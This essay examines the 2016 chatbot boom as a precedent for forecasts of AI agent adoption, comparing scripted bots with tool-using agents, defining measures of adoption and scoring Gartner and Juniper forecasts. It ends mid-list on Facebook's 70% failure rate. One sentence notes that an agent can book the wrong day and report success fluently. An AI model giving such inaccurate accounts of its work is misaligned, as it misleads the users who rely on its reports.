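# What the collapse of the 2016 chatbot boom implies for forecasts of AI agent adoption

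## Messaging bots, AI agents and the ways to count adoption

A chatbot is a program that people use by writing or speaking to it in ordinary language. In 2015 and 2016 several technology companies opened their chat apps to chatbots, and many executives, investors and analysts expected chatbots to replace mobile apps and a large part of customer service. Within two years businesses had abandoned most of the effort. Companies now offer AI agents for many of the same jobs, such as booking restaurants and answering customers' questions, so the earlier wave is a precedent for forecasts of how fast agents will spread. Its usefulness depends on how similar the two technologies are and on what the forecast counts.

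The chatbots of 2016 were messaging bots, which answered users inside chat apps such as Facebook Messenger, mostly by following scripts and matching keywords or intents. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks of several steps with limited human direction. It is built on a large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text.

### The launch, August 2015 to April 2016

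- August 2015: Facebook began testing M, an assistant inside Messenger, as Kokalitcheva reported in *Meet M, Facebook's personal assistant that lives inside Messenger* (2015). M could buy gifts and book restaurants, though with help. According to The Star's *Facebook testing personal digital assistant inside Messenger* (2015), employees known as "M trainers" supervised the software and could make travel arrangements themselves.
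- December 2015: Slack, a workplace chat company, announced an app directory and an $80 million fund for developers who built on its platform, with six investment firms as partners. The source is The Next Web's *Slack introduces $80M developer fund and extensive app directory* (2015).
- January 2016: Chris Messina, who worked with outside developers at Uber and had invented the hashtag, published an essay proclaiming 2016 the year of "conversational commerce", or buying and selling through chat. Grudin (2023), in *ChatGPT and Chat History*, describes executives and investors taking up the message within months.
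- 30 March 2016: Microsoft launched its Bot Framework, a toolkit for building a bot once and connecting it to Skype, Slack, Telegram, text messages and email. At the company's developer conference, Nadella and Myerson (2016), in *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson*, presented the plan, and Nadella, the chief executive, called bots "the new applications".
- 5 April 2016: Kik, a chat app with 275 million registered users, opened a "bot shop" with bots from 16 partners, as Griffith reported in *Kik Launches a 'Bot Shop'* (2016).
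- 12 April 2016: Facebook opened a test version of the Messenger Platform to all developers. Marcus (2016), in *Messenger Platform at F8*, put Messenger's audience at over 900 million people a month.

*Facebook Welcomes 'Chat Bots' to Its Messenger App* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) notes that Telegram had run a bot store since 2015, before Facebook brought bots to Messenger. Facebook added a larger audience and more than 40 partners, including CNN, eBay and Walmart.

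### The pitch

The case for bots began with a complaint about apps. In an early 2016 interview, published by Risman in *Uber's Chris Messina on conversational commerce*, Messina described "app fatigue", saying that new apps struggled to get noticed, that people installed them and never returned, and that most smartphone owners installed none at all. Nearly everyone already messaged friends, so a business could reach its customers in messaging apps. Mark Zuckerberg also said on stage that "no one wants to install an app for each business" (SiliconANGLE, 2016). Bots appealed to developers too because, Griffith wrote, an app needed separate versions for iPhone and Android, while a finished bot could be released on several chat platforms within minutes.

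The premise was partly right. *Almost Half of Smartphone Users Don't Download New Apps* (Farber, 2016) reported that 49% of American smartphone users downloaded no apps in a month, based on data from the measurement firm comScore for the three months to June 2016. About half did download one, which is hard to reconcile with Messina's "most people".

Some people inside the industry doubted the remedy. Ted Livingston, Kik's chief executive, told Griffith that it is "a lot of work to order a pizza by typing it out", even with perfect software on the other side. In *How To Build Bots for Messenger*, Facebook's instructions to developers, Rosenberg (2016) assumed that people would rather tap buttons. The CNN bot that Zuckerberg demonstrated was therefore a row of news stories with three options under each, according to Nieman Lab's *Here are the important announcements for publishers at Facebook's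 F8 keynote* (2016). Most of the pitch was about distribution, meaning where a business should put its software, though many people took it as a claim about machines that could converse.

### How a messaging bot booked a table

A simple restaurant bot might receive the request "book a table for four on Friday". The usual design for handling such requests went back to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the parts of this design.

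1. The chat app passes the message to the restaurant's program through an API, a fixed set of commands by which one program calls another.
2. The program looks for the user's intent by comparing the text with patterns that a developer wrote in advance. Jurafsky and Martin give the pattern for an alarm clock, which fires on phrases such as "wake me" or "set an alarm". The restaurant's version would fire on "book", "reserve" or "table".
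3. The booking intent comes with a form whose blanks are called slots. The program copies "four" into the slot for party size and "Friday" into the slot for the day. The slot for the time stays empty.
4. A decision tree picks the next message. For each empty slot the program sends a question the developer wrote for it, until every slot is full.
5. The program sends the completed form to the booking system and inserts the answer into a ready-made sentence of confirmation.
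6. When the text fits no pattern, the program sends a fallback message, typically an apology for not understanding, or passes the conversation to an employee.

This works well when users phrase requests as expected, but Microsoft's launch demonstration showed how easily they depart from that. One sample customer wanted pizzas delivered "to my crib", and the software could not connect the slang with an address until the presenter labelled the word by hand. Another asked for delivery "to Moscone at 2:00". The bot had classified Moscone, the San Francisco conference centre, as a person, so it replied that it did not understand. The presenter offered both cases as proof of how simple corrections were, but a person had to make each one, and customers keep coming up with new phrasings.

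Facebook researchers tested hand-written rules for chatbots a month after the Messenger launch. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) used restaurant booking as the task. The researchers noted that rules can score 100% on simulated conversations, because the simulator is fully predictable. On real conversations between people and a booking bot, their 28 rules produced the right response 40.7% of the time. The score compares each reply with the one on record, so a few of the misses might have served a customer well enough. The researchers did not attempt rules for chats from a live concierge service, where users made typing errors, wandered off the subject and asked for recommendations or specific information as well as for tables.

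Machine learning eased the second and third steps. Facebook offered developers the Wit.ai Bot Engine, which learned from sample conversations called "stories", whereas earlier bots had relied on rules and a limited set of commands (InfoQ, 2016). But the output was still structured data for a form that someone had to design in advance. *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018) criticised such systems for this. It argued that people also abandon a goal or come back to it later, and that the simulated users that researchers trained their systems on typically did neither. A request for the "closest good restaurant" to a theatre, in the paper's phrase, fits badly into a form with blanks for district and cuisine.

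### The same request through an AI agent

An agent's developer describes the available tools to a language model instead of writing a decision tree. The model then generates either a message to the user or a call to one of the tools. *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents* (2024) includes a typical pair of tools, one that searches for restaurants by name and area and one that books a restaurant given a time, day, number of people and name.

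If a user types "book a table for four on Friday", the model still needs a restaurant and a time. It might generate a question or a search. If it generates a search, the surrounding program runs it and adds the results to the conversation, and the model generates the next step from everything so far. Once it has the details, it generates a booking call. If the restaurant is full, the program adds the failure message to the conversation, and the model can suggest another time. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the model returns control to the user.

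The booking tool's four inputs are equivalent to the slots in the old design, but developers no longer have to foresee the path of the conversation. A user who writes "actually five of us, and Saturday if they're full" has changed one slot and added a condition to another, which a 2016 developer would have had to plan for. Failures can also be harder to notice. A messaging bot visibly stopped when it received an unknown phrase, whereas an agent can book the wrong Friday and report success in fluent prose. The number of fallback messages is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent works.

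Google now offers a version of this, and its own example is nearly the same request: a table for four at a sushi restaurant in Vancouver, Friday at 6 p.m. Google's *Booking restaurants in Canada just got easier with AI* says that the AI Mode of its search engine looks for open tables across several booking platforms and restaurant websites. Google's *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* explains that it does this through live web browsing and direct connections to partners such as OpenTable and Resy. The user then follows a link and makes the reservation. A forecaster should decide whether that counts as a completed task before looking at any figures.

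AI Mode also differs from the bots of 2016 in who owns it. A company chatbot is one that a business provides to its own customers, whatever the technology. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, belongs to none of the companies the user deals with. AI Mode is a general assistant in this sense, because it doesn't belong to the restaurants that diners deal with through it.

### Five measures of adoption

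"Adoption" can mean at least five different things. The right-hand column gives an invented example of a forecast for each.

| Measure | What it counts | Invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Share of organisations or products that offer a bot or agent at all | 60% of retailers will offer an agent |
| Use | Share of people, contacts or transactions that go through it | 10% of customer contacts will go through an agent |
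| Automation rate | Share of requests completed without a human stepping in | Agents will complete 40% of the requests they receive |
| Retention | Share of users, or of deployed systems, still active after a stated time | Half of this year's agents will still be running in a year |
| Return | Measured financial gain from a deployment after its costs | The median deployment will save more than it costs |

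The most prominent figures from the launch period were Messenger's 900 million monthly users and Kik's 275 million registered users. They count people who might have come across a bot but don't show how many did, so they fit in none of these rows.

Slack came closer, with more than 600 apps in its directory in July 2016 and 90% of its paying teams actively using apps (Fortune, 2016). The first figure measures availability, but as a count rather than a share. The second measures use, but it covers all apps, not only bots, and it counts teams. It cannot show how many people in a team used a bot or how much of their work went through one.

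Customers who give up in irritation can inflate the automation rate. They never reach an employee, so a firm that counts only hand-offs will record them as successes. Researchers use a stricter test, the task success rate, which Jurafsky and Martin define as the percentage of times the system booked the right flight or put the right event on the calendar. An accurate automation rate would count only conversations in which no employee stepped in and the customer got what they asked for.

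Little is known about retention and return during the bot wave, and the known results look poor. Grudin cites peer-reviewed studies from 2016 to 2018 in which people settled for simple uses of chatbots and digital assistants or stopped using them. Companies that built bots expected savings from efficiency and smaller staffs, but these were "not often realized". One business that wanted a bot to replace low-paid employees was unhappy to learn that it would have to keep people in the loop and pay expensive engineers for maintenance. Grudin says better numbers are scarce because platform owners control the adoption figures and firms seldom discuss their failed bots openly. Published figures therefore tend to measure availability, which is the easiest to collect and makes adoption look strongest.

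### Why the measures diverge

Take 100 firms of equal size, each with 1,000 customer contacts a month, or 100,000 in all. Sixty of the firms offer a bot, so 60,000 contacts take place where one is available. If 10% of customers at those firms use it, and they get in touch as often as everyone else, the bots receive 6,000 requests. If 40% of those finish unaided, the bots complete 2,400. As a formula:

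share of all contacts automated = availability × use × automation rate = 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.024, or 2.4%

A press release could truthfully report either that 60% of these 100 firms have adopted bots or that 2.4% of their customer contacts are automated. The figure for "use" could also be either 10%, counting only the firms that have a bot, or 6%, counting all 100.

The formula also shows where growth can come from. If every firm offered a bot and nothing else changed, the automated share would rise only from 2.4% to 4%. If instead the bots completed every request they received, it would reach 6%, and if every customer of the 60 firms used the bot, it would reach 24%. Because the factors multiply, doubling both use and the automation rate would raise the share to 9.6%, so a low starting figure does not rule out a fast rise.

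Calculating retention and financial return requires further assumptions. If half the firms shut their bots down within a year and no others start, the share falls to 1.2%. If each automated contact saves $5 of an employee's time, the 2,400 contacts save $12,000 a month, or $200 for each of the 60 firms. A firm whose bot costs $500 a month to run would then lose $300 a month.

The method makes two simplifications that matter when it is applied to real data. It treats all firms as equal in size, but if the 60 adopters handled 90% of all contacts, the automated share would be 3.6%. It also assumes that customers can only use what the firm provides. A diner can use a general assistant to book at a restaurant that has never bought an agent, and a survey of restaurants would miss that booking.

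It is a mistake to read a forecast of one measure as a forecast of another. Analysts in 2016 and 2017 made predictions about several of these measures, and it was easy to summarize them all as "chatbots will take over customer service." Someone who hears that 60% of firms will offer an agent, and plans for 60% of customer service to be automated, will in this example be wrong by a factor of 25 even if the forecast comes true. Likewise, an automated share of 2.4% does not refute a forecast that most firms would have a bot.

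## Scoring the forecasts made for bots

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, made most of the bot forecasts that people still quote. Many of them changed as people repeated them, so the number is often right while the date, or what the number counted, is wrong. Scoring a forecast takes four steps:

1. Find the original wording and its date.
2. Identify the deadline and the measure: availability, use, automation rate, retention or return.
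3. Find the outcome data closest to that measure and date, and note where they differ from it.
4. Give a verdict and say how firm it is, meaning how wrong the data would have to be to reverse it.

Analysts seldom specify whether "by 2020" means the beginning or the end of the year. The verdicts below allow them until the end.

### Forecasts of availability

In February 2018, Gartner (2018) forecast the availability of bots in customer service, predicting that by 2020, 25% of customer service operations would "integrate virtual customer assistant (VCA) or chatbot technology across engagement channels", up from less than 2% in 2017.

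The closest measure of the outcome is a survey of 452 service leaders that Gartner (2019) published in March 2019, in which 37% were piloting or using such bots. The 95% margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n people is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 4.5 percentage points. The true share was therefore probably between 33% and 41%, already above the forecast more than a year before its deadline.

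The survey's broad definition of adoption is a bigger problem than sampling error. The survey counted pilots, and it seems to have counted bots that help employees as well as bots for customers, while the forecast required integration across channels. If a third of the 37% were only running pilots, the share with a working system was about 25%. In the release that put baseline adoption below 2%, a Gartner vice president also said that more than half of organisations had already invested in the technology. Both statements can be true only if far fewer organisations had integrated the technology than had invested in it. The forecast probably came true, but no survey tested whether enough organisations had integrated bots across channels.

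A later survey supports that verdict. In early 2022, 54% of respondents told Gartner (2022) that they used some form of chatbot or similar system for customers. With only 50 respondents, the margin of error is 14 points, but even the low end, 40%, is well above 25%.

The same two surveys suggest that a more ambitious forecast from October 2017 came close, though the data are weak. According to CIO Insight's *Gartner's Strategic Predictions for 2018 & Beyond* (2017), Gartner expected 55% of large enterprises to have at least one bot in production in 2020. Linear interpolation between the surveys' figures of 37% in early 2019 and 54% in early 2022 gives about 47% at the end of 2020. The surveys cover only customer service, and some large enterprises may have had bots only for their own staff, so the share with any bot may have been higher.

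In its October 2017 list, Gartner also predicted that by 2021 more than half of enterprises would spend more each year on bots than on mobile apps (Gartner, 2017). Grudin dates this prediction to October 2016, but it is not in the list Gartner issued that month (Gartner, 2016). Because it compares two budgets, it sets a much higher bar than whether a company has a bot. There are no matching outcome data, but the prediction probably failed, given Grudin's account that the big bot platforms promoted bots less after 2017.

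Gartner's October 2016 list predicted that 20% of brands would abandon their mobile apps by 2019. Gartner repeated the forecast in February 2018 with the same number and deadline. In 2016 its head of research, Daryl Plummer, expected brands to move to improved mobile websites, but in 2018 Gartner expected them to invest in Messenger and WeChat. Evidence for one explanation does not support the other, so the repeated forecast should not count as two.

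### Forecasts about personal assistants

In October 2015, Gartner (2015) predicted that smart agents would "facilitate" 40% of mobile interactions by 2020 and that a "postapp era" would begin to dominate. It meant assistants that would learn a user's habits and eventually act on the user's behalf. In December 2016, Gartner (2016) predicted that 20% of all smartphone interactions would take place through virtual personal assistants, such as Apple's Siri, by 2019. "Facilitate" is loose enough to include an assistant that works in the background, while the second forecast counts only interactions that go through the assistant. If both forecasts measured the same share, it would have to double in about a year.

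Gartner published the second forecast with a survey of 3,021 consumers in the United States, Britain and China. In the survey, 42% of Americans and 32% of Britons had used an assistant on their phones in the previous three months. These figures are shares of people, whereas the forecast was about a share of interactions. Someone who sets one alarm by voice and then does 99 things by touch counts as a user in the survey, but only 1% of their interactions count toward the forecast share. Gartner also reported that 54% of American and British respondents had used Siri in those three months. That is higher than the share who had used any assistant, so Gartner presumably calculated it among assistant users only.

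No outcome data measure exactly what either forecast predicted. Grudin provides indirect evidence, reporting that within a few years the assistants had levelled off at playing music, giving weather forecasts, setting alarms and controlling some household devices. Those uses are unlikely to make up a fifth of everything people do on a phone. The 20% forecast almost certainly failed, and so did the 40% forecast unless "facilitate" covers nearly any software that makes a suggestion.

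In its October 2015 list, Gartner also predicted that autonomous software agents would take part in 5% of all economic transactions by 2020. It meant algorithms that hold money themselves and operate on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, outside human control, rather than the AI shopping agents that readers today will think of. It explicitly excluded the automated agents already trading in 2015, because people controlled the systems around them. Agents that met Gartner's definition fell far short of 5% of the world's transactions, though there is no obvious statistic to prove it.

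The most famous prediction of the period was that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse. Gartner's Plummer said this on stage, but it is not in the company's written list for October 2016, which instead predicts that 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen. TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you'll talk more to machines than a spouse* put the remark in its headline and listed it as one of the ten predictions, but CMO's *Gartner's 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond* describes it as "somewhat tongue in cheek". CIO New Zealand's *Bots, AR and digital giants* reports that a second Gartner analyst, Jenny Beresford, later repeated it, apparently in earnest. Taken literally, the prediction was surely wrong, but it is a poor test of Gartner's forecasting.

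### Forecasts of automated customer service

Customer service has better outcome data. The Register's *Low AI rollout caused by dumb, fashion-victim management* (2018) reported a Gartner prediction that AI conversational agents would handle 20% of customer service interactions by 2020. Another Gartner forecast was 15% by 2021, and Computer Weekly (2020) specified that AI would handle those interactions "completely", so this forecast is for the automated share of all contacts.

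In August 2022, Gartner (2022) estimated that AI automated 1.6% of contact-centre interactions. If that is right, the two forecasts were too high by factors of about 12 and 9.

The estimate was published without a method and is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. TechTarget's *How artificial intelligence in customer service improves CX* describes the 15% forecast as 400% above the 2017 level, which implies that AI already handled 3% that year. The share is unlikely to have fallen by almost half while companies were adding bots. The two estimates probably use different definitions, and the later one may leave out website chats that never reach a contact centre.

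A separate customer survey shows that both forecasts clearly failed. Between December 2022 and February 2023, Gartner (2023) asked 497 customers about their most recent service contact, and 8% had used a chatbot, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. Even at the upper end of that margin, 10.4%, and even if the chatbots had resolved every case alone, the automated share would have been well below 15%.

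Gartner repeated the question three years later, after large language models had made chatbots far more capable. In February and March 2026, Gartner (2026) found that 7% of 3,566 customers had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact. The larger sample reduces the margin of error to 0.8 points, giving a range of 6.2% to 7.8%. The margin on the difference between the two surveys is 2.5 points, so the change could be anything from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 1.5. These margins assume random samples and ignore the rounding of the published figures, but a doubling would still fall well outside that range. Gartner (2026) describes the use of company chatbots as "statistically unchanged since 2022". The same survey found customers about three times as likely to use a third-party AI tool, such as a general assistant, for a service problem, so the lack of growth applies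 to companies' own chatbots and not to AI in general.

Gartner published its 1.6% estimate alongside a forecast that one interaction in ten would be automated by 2026. It does not appear to have published a later figure on the same measure. The 7% from early 2026 is again a rough ceiling, and if chatbots completed half of those contacts, the automated share would be 3.5%. However, Gartner's forecast includes voicebots, and customers who spoke to one by phone may not have reported using a chatbot. The forecast has probably failed, though this is less certain than for the earlier two.

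### Forecasts of savings

Juniper Research's *Chatbots, a Game Changer for Banking & Healthcare, Saving $8 billion Annually* (2017) estimated that chatbots would save $20 million in 2017 and more than $8 billion a year by 2022. Juniper, a British firm that analyses digital markets, expected a bot to save $0.50 to $0.70 per interaction in banking and healthcare. At those rates, saving $8 billion a year would take between 11 and 16 billion interactions annually.

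The forecast implies that savings would more than triple every year, reaching about $66 million in 2018. But Juniper's report the next year estimated savings for 2018 at $6 billion, rising to $11 billion by 2023, according to WRAL TechWire (2018). The starting figure was 300 times the previous report's, while the end figure was less than 50% higher. A third Juniper forecast, in PaySpace Magazine's *Bank cost saving via chatbots to reach $7.3 billion by 2023*, covered only banks and rose from $209 million in 2019 to $7.3 billion in 2023. Together, the last two forecasts imply that banks' share of all chatbot savings would grow from about 3% at the start to two thirds by 2023. Juniper must have changed what it was counting. The totals can't be checked without an independent tally of what companies saved, but estimates of the present that differ by a factor of 300 are a reason to distrust the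 projections built on them.

In its 2017 study, Juniper also made a forecast that is easier to test. It predicted that bots would complete over 75% of healthcare interactions without a human operator in 2022, up from 12%, and over 90% in banking. This loose automation rate counts customers who give up as successes. Gartner's 2023 survey covered other kinds of cases and used a stricter measure, the share of customers' problems that were resolved. Customers who had used a chatbot at some stage resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Juniper's rates were probably too high, although some banks may have reached them by Juniper's own definition.

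In its 2022 release, Gartner also forecast that AI would cut contact centres' labour costs by $80 billion in 2026. If automating a tenth of interactions saved a tenth of the wage bill, the total bill would be $800 billion, or about $47,000 for each of the 17 million contact-centre employees Gartner counted worldwide. That looks high for a workforce spread over rich and poor countries. Gartner also counted partial automation, such as collecting a caller's name and policy number, which could partly explain the high figure. There is no figure for the actual savings. In a survey in early 2026, only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI.

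### The claim that bots would handle 85% of customer service

The best-known number of the bot wave began as a statement about something else. These are some of its versions, nearly all of which credit Gartner:

- 2011: By 2020 customers would "manage 85% of their relationship with the enterprise without interacting with a human". *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Businesses* (2019) quotes this wording and cites it to 2011, as does a 2018 post by Digital Leadership Associates. It apparently comes from the brochure for a Gartner event.
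- 2017: Chatbots would power 85% of customer service interactions by 2022, as Grudin quotes it.
- Undated: "AI bots will power 85%" of these interactions by 2020, in Vonage's *Eight Stats About AI in Customer Service and What They Mean*, a page by a company that sells communications software.
- 2020: Chatbots would manage 85% of all customer interaction by 2020, in the introduction to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2020), a research paper.
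- 2026: 85% of customer interactions will need no human agent by 2027, in AM World Group's *AI Chatbot Statistics 2026*.

The 2011 sentence does not mention bots, and a customer who checks a balance on a website or tracks a parcel is also managing the relationship without a human. Automated assistants were only one part of the shift Gartner predicted. In a January release, Gartner (2015) estimated that nearly 60% of service interactions had needed a human in 2014 and predicted that the share would fall to one third by 2017, through "more radical self-service, communities, alerts and mobile devices". The remaining 15% in 2020 would continue that decline.

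It is unclear whether Gartner ever issued the chatbot version. Its other forecasts for 2020 and 2021 were that AI would handle 20% or 15% of service interactions, which is hard to reconcile with 85%.

The two versions need separate scores. The chatbot version was wrong by a factor of more than ten, since only 8% of customers used a chatbot at all. The score for the original depends on what counts as part of a "relationship". In December 2023, Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers and found that self-service fully resolved only 14% of service issues, although 73% of customers used it at some point. If the 85% referred to service issues, the forecast was far too high. But most dealings with a company don't involve a service issue. Someone who opens a banking app 50 times a year and phones the bank once has managed 98% of those contacts without a human. In that sense, the 2011 forecast may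 well have come true even without chatbots.

Other firms' numbers have similar weaknesses. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Businesses* also quotes the technology company Servion, which expected AI to "power" 95% of customer interactions by 2025. If software that only routes a call counts as powering it, the claim is nearly impossible to refute. The same study quotes an Oracle figure that 80% of sales and marketing leaders already used chatbots or planned to by 2020. That figure comes from a survey of intentions, and respondents could report a plan without committing to it.

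### The scores

The forecasts are in order of publication.

| Forecast | Measure | Nearest outcome | Verdict | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, Oct 2015: smart agents facilitate 40% of mobile interactions by 2020 | Use | No direct data | Probably missed | Low, because "facilitate" is vague |
| Gartner, Oct 2015: autonomous agents take part in 5% of transactions by 2020 | Use | No direct data | Missed as defined | Medium |
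| Plummer, Oct 2016: more conversations with bots than with a spouse by 2020 | Use | No direct data | Missed if literal | Partly a joke |
| Gartner, Dec 2016: 20% of smartphone interactions through assistants by 2019 | Use | No direct data | Almost certainly missed | Medium |
| Juniper Research, May 2017: $8 billion saved a year by 2022 | Return | No independent tally | No verdict | None |
| Juniper Research, May 2017: bots complete over 90% of banking interactions in 2022 | Automation rate | 17% to 58% of cases resolved, other tasks (2023) | Probably missed | Low |
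| Gartner, Oct 2017: over half of enterprises spend more on bots than apps by 2021 | Spending | No direct data | Probably missed | Low |
| Gartner in CIO Insight, Oct 2017: 55% of large enterprises have a bot in 2020 | Availability | 37% (2019), 54% (2022) | Close | Low |
| Gartner, Feb 2018: 25% of service operations have bots by 2020 | Availability | 37% (2019) | Probably met | Medium |
| Gartner in The Register, June 2018: AI handles 20% of service interactions by 2020 | Automated share | 1.6% (2022) | Missed, about 12 times too high | High |
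| Gartner in Computer Weekly, by Feb 2020: AI completes 15% by 2021 | Automated share | 1.6% (2022) | Missed, about 9 times too high | High |
| Gartner, Aug 2022: 10% automated by 2026 | Automated share | At most about 7%, without voicebots (2026) | Probably missed | Low to medium |

### Did forecasts of availability do better?

On the available evidence, the 25% forecast was too low, and the 55% forecast was too high by perhaps a sixth. The two forecasts of automated share that have passed their deadlines and can be checked against data were too high by factors of 9 and 12. They were still too high by factors of about 2 and 2.5 if we set aside the 1.6% estimate and count every contact in which a customer used a chatbot as automated.

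Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The 2022 figures split roughly as follows. With chatbots at 54% of companies and 8% of all customers using one, use at the companies that had one was about 15%. For the automated share to equal 1.6%, the automation rate must have been about 20%:

0.54 × 0.15 × 0.20 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%

The 20% is just the value needed to make the product fit, and the other two figures come from different surveys, one of them very small. But the calculation gives a sense of how far off the forecasts were. With availability at 54%, use and the automation rate would each have had to be about 61% for the automated share to reach 20%.

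The forecast about spending on bots and apps doesn't fit the pattern, because it also concerned companies' decisions but probably failed. The forecasts that came close were only about whether a company would have a bot at all, so a pilot or a single neglected bot would count. Surveys of managers are also likely to overstate availability, because firms that care about the technology may be more willing to answer. The sample is very small, with two hits and two clear misses, and the 15% and 20% forecasts were nearly the same prediction from one firm.

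Gartner also supplies most of the outcome data. It sells advice to companies that buy this technology, which might have tempted it to exaggerate adoption, yet its customer surveys contradict its own forecasts. But a finding that customers avoid chatbots also helps it sell advice on improving them. An independent survey of customers would be more useful than another Gartner release.

A fair test would score every prediction a firm made, not just the boldest ones, which people remember. Plummer claimed 78% accuracy for Gartner's earlier predictions, as CMO reported, but that figure is hard to interpret without the list and the scoring rules. The October 2016 list included a forecast that connected devices would raise demand for data-centre storage by less than 3%, which is a different kind of risk from predicting the end of apps. Gartner's published forecasts also lacked probabilities. A firm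 that gave its 20% forecast a one-in-three chance should be judged less harshly than one that was nearly certain.

Not all analysts were optimistic. In *Predictions 2018*, Forrester, a competitor of Gartner, judged chatbots better suited to experiments, and the retreat that began that year bore this out. According to Nuance, a chatbot vendor, Forrester then predicted that customers would lead a "community-based revolt" against corporate chatbots in 2019. Low use fits the idea that people avoid chatbots, but it is not a revolt. The forecast also contained no number to check, which makes it as hard to score as some optimistic ones.

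## Tracing what was built and what survived

The forecasts about whether companies would have bots were nearly right, so companies evidently built them in large numbers. It is harder to find out what happened to those bots afterwards. Owners of successful bots advertise them, and a few failures, such as Facebook's M, became famous. Most failed bots disappeared quietly, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal, as Grudin describes it.

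To estimate how many chatbots survived, a forecaster can start from a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes and check every entry at the same later date. This avoids the bias of counting only the famous cases, which makes nearly everything look like a failure, or only the bots that still run, which makes nearly everything look like a success. The 40 or so companies that Facebook named as Messenger partners in April 2016 would make a suitable list. Platforms' published totals are quoted more often but are much less useful for this purpose.

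### The number of bots and the money behind them

David Marcus, who ran Messenger, said in September 2016 that it had more than 30,000 bots, up from 11,000 in July (Newton, *Bots are overhyped and underpowered, says the man who runs Facebook Messenger*). The figure usually quoted for 2017 is over 100,000. *Immunizing with information*, a study of how people react when chatbots fail, cites Facebook for a figure of 300,000 active bots by 2019.

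The count therefore kept rising after Facebook had closed M and after the big platforms had begun to promote bots less. But it contains almost no information about survival, because it mixes new bots with old ones:

bots now = bots before + launches − closures

The rise in the published totals from 30,000 bots to 300,000 doesn't show how many of the first 30,000 survived. Developers must have launched at least 270,000 more if all of them survived, and at least 300,000 more if none did.

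The total also counts a neglected bot the same as one with a million customers. The Ringer's *The Chatbot Revolution Is on Hold* (2017) found that many of Messenger's bots were clunky repackagings of mobile web pages. Well-known companies seem to have built only a small share of the bots. Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot* (2017) reports that in the summer of 2016 CB Insights, a firm that tracks startups, listed 51 corporate chatbots in travel, retail and insurance. The list was incomplete and left out other industries, but Messenger alone had 11,000 bots by then.

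Grudin estimates that there were around a million chatbots worldwide in 2017, based on the platforms' own reports of what they hosted. That figure is hard to compare with Facebook's count of 300,000 active bots on the largest platform two years later, because a hosted bot may never have had a user and Facebook gave no definition of "active" with its count.

The investment is even harder to total than the number of bots. Slack's $80 million fund was the largest sum announced at the start of the wave, but it was open to developers of any kind of Slack app and may not all have been spent. Individual startups raised much less. Poncho, a weather bot, raised $4.4 million, according to the research site AIMultiple. CB Insights counted seven bot startups that raised their first round of funding in July 2016.

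Some companies built their strategy around bots. Ethan Bloch did this with Digit, his successful personal savings company. Grudin recounts that by January 2018 Bloch was telling *Inc.* magazine he could not say chatbots were dead because "I don't even know if they were ever alive". Cases like Digit make it risky to measure the survival of bots by counting surviving startups, since a company can outlive its bot strategy and still appear in a database as a survivor.

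A year after Kik opened its bot shop, its chief executive, Livingston, argued that bots needed close links to payment systems to survive, while Rurik Bradbury of LivePerson wanted them to work better with skilled human agents. Opus Research (2017), which follows the market for digital assistants, described the disagreement. LivePerson sells software for human agents, so Bradbury had a commercial interest in his answer. But neither defended the original idea of a standalone bot.

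### Facebook M

M was the most ambitious of the bot projects. ITPro's *Facebook launches personal assistant for Messenger* explained that human trainers took over when the software could not answer. Each request they completed also gave the software an example to learn from, and with enough examples it was supposed to do the work alone.

Fortune (2015) doubted that the arrangement could grow from a small test to Messenger's 700 million users. It also noted that M, even with human help, could not call an Uber when a journalist asked. People inside the company were enthusiastic at first. According to The Information's *Behind Facebook's Messenger Missteps* (2016), testers could use M to buy cinema tickets or order piñatas for employees' birthday parties, but people did most of this work.

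According to the same article, Facebook's AI researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of queries before it could book a restaurant without human help. The estimate later grew to many millions, said a person who knew about the planning.

The effect of that change can be roughly estimated from M's audience, which Quartz put at about 2,000 people in California over its whole life. If each of them had asked for a restaurant once a week, a generous assumption, M would have collected 104,000 restaurant requests a year. It would have reached 50,000 in about six months and five million in 48 years. Facebook could have collected them sooner by admitting more users, but since employees completed most requests, it would have needed almost proportionally more employees. The project would therefore have remained expensive until M had learned enough to handle more requests without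 them.

The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) and Quartz both put the test at about 2,000 people, whereas other press accounts give 10,000. The difference matters little here, because even with 10,000 users, five million requests would have taken almost ten years, and either figure is a tiny fraction of Messenger's audience. M was never available widely enough for its closure to show whether the public wanted it.

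In April 2017 Facebook released a fully automated assistant, also called M, to all Messenger users in the United States. Opus Research listed its six functions: suggesting stickers, helping with payments, sharing a location, coordinating plans, starting a poll and hailing a ride. Each followed a nearly fixed series of steps. The human-staffed assistant had failed to hail a ride in 2015, but the automated one could because Facebook had built that function in advance.

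Accounts of the closure often confuse the two products. Grudin, for instance, writes that Facebook released M to a small number of people in 2017 and shut it down months later. In fact, the assistant with human trainers ran from August 2015 until Facebook closed it on 19 January 2018. The automated suggestions stayed in Messenger, and the contractors moved to other jobs at the company. Facebook told The Register that it had "learned a lot" but would not say how many people had worked on M or what it had cost. Reports at the time said that M had never automated more than 30% of its requests.

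### The 70% failure rate

People who write about the bot wave often cite a 70% failure rate for Facebook's bots. The figure comes from a February 2017 article by The Information, *How Messenger and "M" Are Shifting Gears*, and people have since used it to mean at least three different things.

- **Requests that needed a human.** Digiday explained the failure rate as meaning that bots could handle only 30% of requests without some human intervention.
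- **Requests that failed.** MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* (2017) gave the correct explanation in its text, but anyone who read only the headline would conclude that 70% of requests went unanswered.
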